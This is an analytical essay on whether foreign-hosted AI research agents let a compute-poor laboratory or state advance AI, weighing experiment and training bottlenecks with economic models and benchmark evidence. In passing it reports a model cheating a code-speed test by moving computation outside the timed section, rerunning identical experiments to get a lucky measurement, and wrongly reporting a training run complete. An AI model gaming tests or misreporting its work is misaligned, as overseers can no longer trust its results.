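# Foreign-hosted AI research agents and the limits set by a recipient's own compute

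## What hosted research agents are and which argument they bear on

A hosted research agent is an AI system that does research for a foreign company or state while its model runs on someone else's servers. The provider is the company or state that runs the agent on its own servers, and the recipient is the one that directs the agent and receives its work. The agent is a language model with access to tools. It can read files, write and run programs, check the output, and work for hours without a person operating it.

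Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 AI chips and 50 researchers (the numbers here are illustrative). It signs a contract with a provider abroad that lets it direct 5,000 AI agents. The agents read papers, propose changes to how the laboratory's models learn, write the code to test those changes, and analyse the results. They run on the provider's chips, so the laboratory can keep its own 2,000 for experiments.

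AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, and whoever has many chips can run many of them. According to a common argument in AI policy, a country or company with few chips cannot benefit in the same way, because it lacks the computing power ("compute") to turn AI labor into better AI. Hosted agents supply this labor without using the recipient's chips. How much this weakens the argument depends on what else the recipient needs chips for.

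### The inputs to AI research

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish several inputs that people often conflate when they talk about compute. Research labor is the thinking, coding and analysis done by people or AI systems. Inference compute runs trained models, so AI labor uses it whenever an agent reads or writes. Experimental compute is used to test ideas, mostly through small trial training runs. Training compute is used for the final run that produces a model for release. Data is the text and other material that a model learns from.

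In their model, labor, AI capabilities, inference compute and experimental compute improve algorithms. Better algorithms, combined with training compute and data, produce more capable models. They define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. By one simple measure, the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A recipient would want its agents to produce gains of this kind.

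A developer that works only with its own chips has to divide them among several uses. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists seven: pre-training, mid-training and post-training (successive stages in making a model), evaluation, experimentation, internal inference for coding and research agents, and deployment to customers. The paper suggests that a shift towards internal inference could reveal growing automation of a company's research. That measure would miss hosted agents, because the recipient would record no inference for them and the provider would record their work as service to a customer.

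According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether developers short of compute can compete, most compute spending at AI laboratories goes to experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers with small budgets by American standards, also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

### One cycle of work

Say the laboratory wants to know whether a new optimizer, the rule by which a model adjusts itself during training, would reach the same quality with less compute. The work goes round like this:

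1. A researcher at the recipient writes the task and attaches the relevant code and earlier results. An ordinary office computer is enough. The task and the attachments cross the border to the provider.
2. The model reads the material, compares possible designs and writes the code for a test. This happens on the provider's chips and uses inference compute. The code and a plan for the experiment cross back.
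3. A control program at the recipient, on ordinary processors, checks the code and puts the job in the queue for the cluster. Nothing crosses the border.
4. The cluster trains a batch of small models, some with the old optimizer and some with the new one. This takes the recipient's chips, for a day or perhaps a week. Again nothing crosses, and the agent can work on another task in the meantime.
5. The control program sends the results to the provider: error messages, and measurements of how quickly each small model learned. The trial models stay at home.
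6. The model interprets the results, on the provider's chips once more, and sends back either a conclusion or the code for the next trial.

After many rounds, the recipient collects the changes that worked and uses them to train a full-sized model. It uses its own chips both for this training and for serving the model to users later.

Only text crosses the border in either direction, so the provider can see a good deal of the recipient's research. The recipient keeps the code and the findings even if the provider later ends the service.

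A recipient can buy more thinking from agents hosted abroad by expanding its contract, but its own chips limit how many trials it can run. If a typical trial occupies 16 chips for a day, a cluster of 2,000 chips can run 125 trials a day. That is two or three trials a day for each of 50 researchers, but only one every 40 days for each of 5,000 agents. Most of the agents' value would then have to come from thinking that makes better use of the chips, for instance by picking better trials, catching faulty code before it reaches the cluster, stopping hopeless runs early or rewriting programs so that each chip does more work.

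The size of the gain also depends on what the recipient would do without hosting. If it would run the 5,000 agents at home and they would fill half its cluster, hosting doubles its trials from about 62 a day to 125. A recipient that would otherwise run no agents gains a great deal of labor but no extra trials. In both cases, the hosted model may also be better than any the recipient could run itself, a gain in quality that a count of chips doesn't measure.

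### Arrangements that resemble hosting

Several other arrangements also give a recipient the use of foreign AI, and they relieve different shortages.

| Arrangement | Chips that run the agents | Chips that run the experiments | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted agents | Provider's | Recipient's | Provider |
| Hosted agents, with experiments at the provider | Provider's | Provider's | Provider |
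| Rented chips | Rented, under the recipient's control | Rented or the recipient's own | Owner of the data center |
| Transfer of model weights | Recipient's | Recipient's | Nobody, once the recipient has a copy |

A company that rents chips in a foreign data center decides what runs on them, whereas a buyer of hosted agents receives finished work and has no machine to program. The renter can train a full model, so rental eases every shortage at once. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reports in its policy paper *2028* (2026), citing the Financial Times, that Alibaba and ByteDance now train their flagship models on export-controlled US chips in Southeast Asia. Carnegie Endowment (2026) judged that Chinese companies probably also use data centers inside the United States but prefer third countries, where Washington has less power to collect intelligence. The remote access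 rule, an interim final rule that the US Commerce Department issued in November 2026, addresses this kind of rental.

A recipient that holds a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run the agents without the provider's consent. But it must supply its own chips, so it again faces the shortage that hosting removes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes both routes in its plan for a US-led partnership of allies. Either users reach the frontier model directly through an API, an interface through which their programs send it requests, or a licensed body in the partner state receives the model and offers the API itself.

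In the variant most easily confused with plain hosting, the provider also runs the experiments. The agent tests its code on the provider's cluster and reports the outcome. The recipient then gets compute as well as labor, so its success would be poor evidence of what labor can do without the provider's compute. The difference between the two arrangements is a matter of degree, since even an agent that checks a few lines of code on the provider's server uses a little of the provider's compute. The difference starts to matter when trial training runs are done on the provider's cluster abroad.

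Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, relies on the same access as a hosted research agent, but the recipient uses the outputs as training data for its own model rather than as designs, code and analysis for its research. A recipient could use one account for both. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of both distilling American models and using them as tools in their own AI research.

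### Why a provider might offer access

The most obvious motive for offering foreign access to hosted research agents is revenue. Writing on international AI governance adds a political motive, which is to offer states access in exchange for restraint in AI development. A state that agrees not to build frontier AI gives up the benefits it expected from building it. Access restores some of those benefits, and the provider can withdraw it if the state breaks the agreement.

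Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, list three things that leading states could share: access to advanced systems (through applications, APIs or open models), development resources such as chips, and a portion of the financial proceeds. They suggest tying these benefits to compliance with safety protocols. GovAI's short web version, also titled *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, adds that sharing could ease a race by making losing it seem less harmful. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) likewise treats the distribution of AI resources and technologies as a way to bring states behind the frontier into a treaty. Under the agreement in MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the United States and China would lead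 a coalition that restricts large training runs and dangerous AI research but preserves access to current, safe applications.

These proposals cover AI systems and applications in general, and they don't fit agents that do AI research well. If a state promises not to build a frontier model and in return receives 5,000 agents that can do AI research around the clock, the bargain is safe only as long as a shortage of chips, or the provider's supervision, keeps the state from using the agents to build one. Dennis and colleagues make the related point that a large amount of one development resource may be worth little by itself, such as advanced compute in a country without the technical talent to use it. Hosted agents create the opposite situation, in which a country has plenty of talent but little compute.

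Many states could be recipients. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI, and predicts that model access will become an instrument of diplomacy. To get access, a state might have to limit its technology cooperation with China, give security commitments or align its procurement. According to the paper, the United Arab Emirates accepted terms of this kind in its partnership with the United States. Those terms required alignment with Washington rather than a promise to hold back in AI development.

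A formal offer of hosted agents to a rival looks unlikely. Anthropic's terms prohibit the use of its services in China, as ChinAI's *Claude Code's Future in China?* (2026) notes, but individual developers there use them anyway. ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens* describes an open grey market in which resellers, known as transfer stations, sell access to Anthropic's models for as little as a tenth of the official price. ChinAI also quotes the newsletter writer Afra Wang, who met a few dozen AI developers in Hangzhou, Liangzhu and Shanghai around January 2026 and found none who used Chinese coding tools. Wang acknowledged possible confirmation bias, and a few dozen contacts are not a representative sample. Still, some hosted labor evidently reaches a rival's engineers through individual subscriptions, though this is very different from supplying 5,000 agents under contract.

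### The compute-scarcity argument and its three premises

Anthropic makes the strongest version of the argument. It holds that better algorithms do not replace compute, because laboratories discover them through experiments that need compute. As AI systems take over more of the research, it argues, an advantage in compute would become an advantage in algorithms and then a lasting lead. Anthropic sells such systems and campaigns for tighter export controls, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reaches a similar conclusion on less partisan grounds. It calculates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI together, and it judges that efficiency probably cannot make up for a tenfold gap. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over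 three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) disagrees with the argument, saying that progress no longer comes from raw computing power alone and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has worked around its shortage.

Applied to AI labor, the argument has three premises:

- The recipient cannot run the agents.
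- The recipient cannot run the experiments that the agents' ideas call for.
- The recipient cannot train the resulting model and serve it to users.

All three have a counterpart in Epoch AI's essay. Companies with more compute can put more of the best AI systems to work on their own research, which could widen the gap in capabilities even if the gap in compute stayed the same. Companies with less compute find it harder to experiment, train bigger models and serve many users.

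Hosting removes the premise that the recipient needs its own compute to run the agents. The remaining dispute is over whether it has enough compute for experiments and for training and serving models. If either shortage were an absolute barrier, the recipient would stay behind even if the other were solved. In practice, both are partial limits, and these uses draw on the same chips. A cluster that doesn't have to run agents has more room for experiments, and an algorithm that halves the compute needed for a given model makes the final training run feasible sooner. The disagreement is therefore about how much each shortage holds the recipient back, and a general statement that compute matters does not settle it.

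Anthropic's paper treats compute as the input without which talent, data and algorithms are useless. Yet in the scenario it warns against, Chinese laboratories approach parity partly by continuing to use American models for AI research. The two claims are compatible if access to those models helps somewhat and compute is the main limit, but Anthropic does not estimate how much of the catching up comes from that access and how much from chips the laboratories smuggle, buy or rent.

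On experiments, the disagreement is largely about the value of one number, the elasticity of substitution. It is the percentage by which a producer shifts the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If ovens become 10 percent more expensive relative to bakers' wages, a bakery's owner would like to use more bakers per oven. If the ratio of bakers to ovens rises by only 2 percent, because bread still needs an oven, the elasticity is 0.2. If the bakery can switch to hand-made cold desserts and the ratio rises by 20 percent, the elasticity is 2.

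Economists call two inputs complements if their elasticity of substitution is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. The difference is large when one input is fixed and the other becomes abundant. With a fixed number of ovens, adding bakers raises output only toward a ceiling if the elasticity stays below 1, but without limit if it is above 1. For a recipient of hosted agents, research labor corresponds to the bakers and experimental compute to the ovens.

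Two similar terms in the same literature mean something else. Cunningham and colleagues use a plain elasticity, which is the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1 percent. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses an elasticity of substitution between research tasks.

### A debate about a different kind of developer

Very little published work deals directly with hosted agents and a recipient short of chips. The arguments on each side come mainly from a debate about whether AI systems that improve AI could make a leading laboratory's progress speed up and keep speeding up without more chips or more people. Tadepalli's simulations produce such an acceleration in 49 percent of cases. That figure does not carry over to a recipient, because "compute" in his model means only inference compute, which is the constraint that hosting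 removes. He says the model does not cover bottlenecks in experiments or training, and a recipient would still face both.

A recipient of hosted agents also gets its research labor from a different source. In Tadepalli's model, the supply of AI research labor is X = ν × Z, where Z is the laboratory's stock of chips and ν is the research work that one unit of compute yields. Each discovery raises ν, so the same chips supply more labor the next year. For a recipient, both ν and Z belong to the provider, and the recipient's own discoveries change neither.

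Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for growth that feeds itself, which in their baseline model is a + b × c > 1. Here a is the percentage by which the pace of algorithmic improvement changes when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent, with AI capabilities held constant; b is the same for a 1 percent rise in AI capabilities; and c is the percentage by which capabilities rise with 1 percent more algorithmic efficiency. The product b × c represents the loop in which better AI finds better algorithms, which make better AI. A recipient's discoveries do not improve the provider's model, so while hosted agents do the work, c is zero and the loop contributes nothing. The agents still boost the recipient's algorithmic progress, but the provider decides by how much. The recipient could close the loop by using its own improved model as a researcher, but it would then have to run that model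 on its own chips, which hosting had made unnecessary.

Parker Whitfill, one of Cunningham's co-authors, comes closest to describing the arrangement from the recipient's side in *Parker Whitfill's quick takes*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In Whitfill's hypothetical, OpenAI's GPT-6 trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A fast follower then uses GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and takes the lead without having paid for any of the research behind the earlier models. Whitfill asks whether a developer could stop its model from helping competitors, by law or by technical means, but does not discuss where the follower would get the chips for GPT-9.

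## The view that hosted agents remove much of the constraint

Optimists about hosted agents point to the waste in AI research. Most ideas fail, some jobs crash, and training code rarely uses a chip's full capacity. Laboratories often tolerate this waste because an engineer's time costs more than the chips it would save. With thousands of hosted agents, labor becomes cheap relative to chips, and much of the tedious work of reducing waste becomes worth doing.

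The laboratory with 2,000 chips and 50 researchers can run 125 trials a day. On the optimistic view, 5,000 agents could increase the number of trials, or the amount the laboratory learns from each one, enough that its shortage of chips would limit it much less. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note from the research nonprofit Forethought, gives the fullest version of this argument. Like most of the debate, it concerns a leading laboratory, but a recipient could save compute in the same ways.

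### Fewer wasted trials

An agent can save compute by choosing better trials to run. If better choices raise the share of trials that yield a usable improvement from one in twenty to one in ten, the laboratory gets twice as many improvements from the same chips.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of this kind of judgment. The company found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, rated the AI's next step above the researcher's in 51 percent of cases for the best model of November 2025, and in 64 percent for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the AI's step higher only about 20 percent of the time. Agents would therefore help most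 when a researcher is going wrong, and the recipient would still need a way to tell when that is happening. Better choices also can't remove the need for trials, since a trial is only worth running if its result is uncertain.

Agents can also waste compute. The system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a session in which the model had finished optimizing a program and then ran about 160 more experiments. Most of them reran identical code to get a lucky measurement. A recipient with a small cluster would have to limit how many experiments its agents run.

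Another way to save compute is to make each trial smaller. A model with a tenth of the parameters, trained on a tenth of the text, takes about a hundredth of the compute. If tests at several small sizes fall on a smooth curve, researchers can extend the curve to estimate the result at full size. Forethought points out that over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The world could therefore run fewer and fewer experiments near the size of the largest models, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down.

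However, *The Smol Training Playbook*, Hugging Face's account of how it trained its own language model, warns that promising small-scale results sometimes fail to carry over to larger runs. Anthropic had a similar experience when it gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best expected performance in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours with only about $18,000 of compute, but the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

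A deeper problem may be that some algorithmic gains only appear at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Hans Gundlach and co-authors that pre-training algorithms improve by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at the largest. They illustrate the extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing. A recipient in this position would have too little compute to benefit from its excellent algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful explanation, which is that developers may have found algorithms that favor large scale because they were scaling up. In that case, a recipient could direct its agents towards methods that suit a small cluster.

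Agents could also watch trials as they run and stop the bad ones. If 80 percent of the laboratory's trials are useless, and an agent can recognize each of these a quarter of the way through, the average trial takes 40 percent as much compute, and the cluster can run about 312 trials a day instead of 125. The saving depends on how soon a failure becomes visible. Some methods learn slowly at first and overtake the others later, so a strict stopping rule would also throw away good ideas. Forethought lists early stopping among the things abundant labor could do, but does not measure how much it would save.

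Crashed and faulty runs waste compute as well, and often yield little information. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade once began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude, which had access to the cluster, tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally have taken two to three days. Hugging Face restarted one training run after a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would be a large loss of compute for anyone with a small cluster. But preventing failures can recover only the compute that they waste. If failures take up a fifth of all chip time, preventing all of them increases useful compute by a quarter. Agents also make mistakes. Mythos Preview once reported that a training run was complete because it had mistaken the target number of tokens for the number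 processed.

### Faster training code

The largest figure supporting the optimistic view comes from a test Anthropic used to run on each new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make that code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code. The score is the average speed-up over the starting code.

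Claude Opus 4 reached about 3x in May 2025. Opus 4.5 later reached 16.5x, Opus 4.6 34x, and Mythos Preview about 52x in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x. In some attempts, Mythos Preview cheated by moving the computation outside the timed part of the program, and Anthropic excluded those attempts from the score.

The laboratory's trials won't all run 52 times faster, which would let its cluster run 6,500 a day. The score depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and a working laboratory's engineers have already made many of the easy improvements. Anthropic says that the figure is not a real-world training speed-up, and that the useful comparisons are of models with each other and with the human researcher.

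METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI agents, tested how much agents could improve code that people had already heavily optimized. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR started its agents from a record set in March 2026, gave each 32 chips, and spent up to $10,000 per run over five days. When it re-checked the results, Claude Opus 4.8 had gained about 1.5 percent and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. The contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

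The models and tasks differ, but much of the gap between 52x and 1.5 percent probably comes from differences in the starting code. A recipient that is new to large-scale training and has never tuned its code could gain a lot, while one with experienced engineers should expect a gain closer to METR's result.

Experiments made up about 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most of METR's runs. Under hosting, the recipient would have to run those experiments on its own chips. METR thinks its agents used chips inefficiently because they had constant access to them. Human contributors were more economical. Two prolific ones, who had set 25 records between them, had each spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on compute, and one told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." This supports the optimists, since thinking was the scarce input in a real case of AI research. However, the case is unusually favorable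 to their view because a complete training run takes less than two minutes.

Even a real 52-fold increase in trials would increase progress by less than 52-fold, because the laboratory would try its most promising ideas first and each further batch of trials would yield less. Anthropic expects that, because returns diminish over time, doubling the rate of progress takes far more than doubling headcount or productivity per person. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports no sustained doubling of the company's pace of AI research that the company can attribute to AI. Anthropic did not run the training-code test on that model because recent models had already passed the highest human baselines on many such tasks.

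### Domestic chips and training data

A recipient that can't buy enough foreign chips may have domestic ones that it uses inefficiently. Developers write most AI software for Nvidia's chips, and moving it to another design means rewriting kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on a chip. If poor software limits 1,000 domestic chips to a quarter of their potential speed and agents raise this to half by rewriting kernels, the recipient gains as much as it would from another 1,000 chips with the old software. The hardware's speed and memory limit this gain.

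Published evidence on agents doing this work is thin. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview made a kernel about 399 times faster, and Anthropic equates a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of human work. The model did less well when a user asked for a tutorial on adapting optimizations for graphics processors, the usual AI chips, to a different type of accelerator. It made several factual errors and invented a function, and the user still found errors after asking twice for fact-checking. A tutorial is a harder test in one respect, because it can be written without running any code. Code that calls a nonexistent function fails at once, so an agent with a few domestic chips to test on could correct many of its own mistakes, which makes porting software a good use of hosted labor.

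Agents could also produce training data and environments, and much of this work needs few chips. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a checker rewards success. A training environment supplies the tasks and the checker. One example is a broken program with tests that pass once the model repairs it. Agents can write such environments in large numbers, and ordinary processors can run the tests. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's claim that most algorithmic progress comes from better data. They think AI systems could help design future environments, whereas better filtering of pre-training text seems to be a one-time boost.

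The recipient still needs its own chips for its model to attempt the tasks, often many times each, and learn from the results. Finding out whether a new set of tasks improves the model also takes a training run. Agents can therefore remove a shortage of good tasks, but a recipient with plenty of tasks and few chips would gain little from more tasks.

### Forethought's argument about bottlenecks

All these mechanisms let labor substitute for compute to some extent. Forethought addresses how far this can go, in response to Epoch AI's warning that a shortage of compute could soon stop software-driven progress. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution for AI research, and gave as an example a value of 0.7 between labor and capital in US manufacturing.

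The argument uses a standard formula from economics:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, K is compute and L is research labor. The weight α measures how much compute matters relative to labor, and Forethought sets it at 0.5. The parameter ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ), so an elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. A negative ρ makes labor and compute complements, so a fixed stock of chips sets a maximum pace, as the ovens do in the bakery.

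The table gives the pace of progress that the formula implies when compute stays fixed, as a multiple of the starting pace.

| Research labor | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times as much | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times as much | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No limit |

If each of the 5,000 agents did as much as one of the 50 researchers, the laboratory would have about 100 times as much labor and would progress roughly four to ten times as fast. The recipient would gain a lot even under the value from manufacturing. The three columns differ greatly only when labor increases much more than 100-fold.

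Forethought thinks that estimates from manufacturing overstate the bottleneck in AI research. The studies behind them typically observe the ratio of labor to capital varying by a factor of about two, whereas a large supply of AI labor would change it by several orders of magnitude. Most also cover short periods. Given more time, producers can reorganize their work around whatever has become plentiful, and estimates over longer periods put ρ closer to zero.

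The studies also count workers without accounting for how smart or fast they are. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that a laboratory would progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best employee rather than its median one. Factories also have no real equivalent of testing an idea at small scale, and "optimising every part of the stack" would gain much less in a washing-machine factory than in AI. Some routes to better AI may need few large experiments, and developers can choose the route that compute limits least.

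Perhaps Forethought's most useful point for a recipient is that research needs experiments, and compute matters because experiments run on it. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Under hosting, a recipient's discoveries therefore still help its own research by reducing the compute each experiment needs.

Some of the other points apply less well to hosted agents. The provider decides how smart and fast the agents are. Forethought also gives a toy example in which unlimited AI researchers replace compute entirely by doing an experiment's arithmetic in their heads. With hosted agents, this would move the experiment to the provider's chips and run it extremely inefficiently.

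In a note it calls rough, Forethought concludes that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0. It bases this partly on its judgment, informed by talking to AI researchers rather than by measurement, that a maximum speed below ten times the current pace is implausible. It gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could increase effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year. A much smaller increase would still benefit a recipient.

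Setting α = 0.5 also favors labor. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models, which suggests a weight nearer two-thirds for compute. With that weight and ρ = −0.2, 100 times as much labor makes progress about 3 times as fast instead of 6, and the maximum speedup falls from 32 times to under 8.

### The follower's advantage

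Most recipients would start behind the leading laboratories, so part of their research would take less compute. If a leader tries 100 changes and finds five that work, a follower that learns which five can test those, adjust them to its own model and skip most of the rest.

Hosted agents are well suited to reproducing published research. On CORE-Bench, an AI system receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic, success rates rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. A follower would often have a harder task than the benchmark's, since leading laboratories don't publish the code for their best methods.

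METR's data on the NanoGPT contest give a rough idea of how much effort copying saves. Changes that contributors invented took about eight times as much human effort per 1 percent of speed-up as changes they imported. The early records, which mostly imported or adapted known techniques, cost around $200 of labor for each 1 percent of speed-up, compared with about $2,500 for later ones.

These figures probably exaggerate the advantage. Contributors did most of their importing early, when the code was slow and any improvement was easier to find. METR also used a language model to estimate the hours, and the estimates agreed only weakly with what contributors remembered. Of the six records that METR asked contributors about in detail, the three that clearly drew on outside literature took about as much effort for their gains as the other three. The data also cover hours of work but not compute,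 so they don't show how many trial runs a follower avoids.

Estimates of algorithmic progress give a better idea of the compute needed to catch up, at least for the final training run. The estimates Cunningham and colleagues collect imply that the compute needed for a given capability falls each year to between a third and a tenth of its previous level. A follower using today's methods to match a two-year-old model would need between a ninth and a hundredth of the original training compute. If efficiency at the follower's scale improved by only a factor of 1.5 a year, the rate Gundlach and co-authors estimate for small-scale pre-training, the follower would need about 44 percent.

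The follower saves this much only if it knows the methods. Some appear in papers and open models, but it would have to rediscover the others through its own trials. The advantage also shrinks as the follower approaches the leaders, because there is less left to copy, and the leaders keep advancing.

### Gains that stall

The main objection to the optimistic view, raised by Cunningham and colleagues, is that AI will probably improve some parts of model training much more than others, which can produce a "growth spurt" that soon ends. One reason it can end is that some parts have little room to improve. If kernels already run at 50 percent efficiency, agents can at most double that efficiency, however many of them work on it.

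Progress can also stall because of the parts that agents don't improve. Suppose training consists of two necessary processes that each use half the compute. Because their compute adds up, overall efficiency A is given by 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂, where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. If agents make one process 52 times as efficient and leave the other unchanged, total compute falls only to 51 percent of what it was, so overall efficiency doesn't quite double.

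An optimist can reply that savings from different sources multiply. If the laboratory doubled the speed of its code, stopped bad runs early and prevented failed ones, it could run 6.25 times as many trials (2 × 2.5 × 1.25). That is about 780 a day, so each of its 5,000 agents would get one every six days instead of every 40. This would greatly help a laboratory that is trying to catch up, but it could only happen once, because more agents could save little more after the code is fast and few runs are wasted.

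Further gains would have to come from better algorithms, which may still have much room to improve, given that the compute needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold. But these gains can be expensive to test. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more where checking a result is cheap, as in making inference more efficient, than where it is costly, as with new model architectures. METR notes that developers may have to spend millions of dollars on training compute before they can measure how well a pre-training algorithm performs on frontier models. Hosted agents could propose many such algorithms, but a recipient with a small cluster could test few of them at that scale.

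## The view that experiments and training runs still hold the recipient back

If each of the laboratory's 5,000 hosted agents proposes one trial a day and the cluster can run 125, the queue grows by 4,875 trials a day. After a month, the cluster would need more than three years to clear it. A contract for another 5,000 agents would lengthen the queue, but the cluster would still run only 125 trials a day.

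Pessimists about hosted agents therefore think hosting removes the smaller obstacle, the need for chips to run the agents, but leaves the shortage of chips for experiments, training and serving. If the laboratory's own agents would have used only a tenth of its cluster, hosting lets it run just 11 percent more trials.

### What five researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* (2025) describes interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies about an extreme version of this situation. In the scenario, each employee of their company gets 30 AI copies with the same skills, and each copy thinks 30 times as fast as a person, so the company has 900 times as much research labor. The copies run on extra compute, much as hosted agents do, while the company's compute for experiments and training keeps growing at its usual rate.

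Most of the five researchers named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said experiments are already backlogged waiting for compute, so abundant labor would not speed up progress enormously. Overall, they guessed that progress would be roughly 2 to 20 times as fast. The table gives each researcher's estimate of the overall pace, followed by the speed-up that three improvements would bring to the experimental part of a project.

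| Researcher | Overall pace | Experiments without bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| 2 | About 3 times | 1.5 to 2 times | Less than from removing bugs | More than from removing bugs |
| 3 | 20 times | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 4 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 times | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 5 times | Very large, no figure |
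| 5 | 3 to 10 times | 5% | 10 to 15% | 15 to 20% |

All these estimates are far below 900, but they are not small. In the formula from Forethought's note on bottlenecks, increasing labor 900-fold with fixed compute makes progress about 5 times as fast at ρ = −0.4 and about 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2. The researchers who called compute the main constraint expected gains about as large as those the optimistic note implies.

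They disagreed most about how much could be gained by choosing experiments better. One thought many researchers already choose well, and that noise in the results limits how well anyone can choose. Another thought the value of experiments follows a power law, so a few are worth far more than the rest and the copies could pick more of those.

How much a laboratory with a long queue gains from more proposals depends heavily on how the value of ideas is distributed. Suppose the agents rank their 5,000 daily proposals perfectly and the cluster tests the best 125. If the value of ideas follows a bell curve, the tested ideas are on average 2.3 standard deviations better than the mean. If the agents produce ten times as many proposals and the cluster still tests 125, this rises to 3.1, an improvement of about a third. If values instead follow a power law in which doubling the value threshold leaves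 a quarter as many ideas above it, the same increase in proposals makes the average tested idea about three times as valuable. Real agents would rank less accurately, so the gain would be smaller in both cases.

The researchers also expected small experiments to benefit more than large ones. The time needed to write code often limits small experiments, and AI copies could write it much faster. Large runs lose little time to bugs, because developers usually try the code at a small scale first.

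The sample is very small, and the interviewers found all five people through their professional contacts. The interviews took place in March 2024, a year before publication, and AI agents could do little research at the time. Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. Researcher 5 rated three improvements that multiply to less than 1.5, yet expected progress to be 3 to 10 times as fast. The company in the scenario also has a growing supply of compute, which a recipient under export controls may not have.

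### Gains that small trials miss

If agents mostly speed up small experiments, a recipient needs the results to hold for large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) examines whether past improvements in pre-training saved the same proportion of compute at every scale. It describes the gain from a new algorithm as a function f(C), where the new algorithm needs compute C/f(C) to reach the quality the old one reaches with C. An algorithm is scale-dependent if f changes with C.

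They first took a small Transformer, the design behind most current language models, and swapped its components for alternatives one at a time. Most swaps changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. They then trained Transformers of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and compared them with LSTMs, an older design. For each design, they fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute:

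L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

L is the model's prediction error, 1.9 is the assumed error that no model can avoid, and A is a constant. The exponent α measures how quickly more compute reduces the error. It was 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. These values imply that f(C) grows in proportion to C^0.28, so the Transformer's advantage nearly doubles whenever C rises tenfold. In the experiments, the advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold. Extrapolating to a 2023 training budget gives an advantage of about 350-fold.

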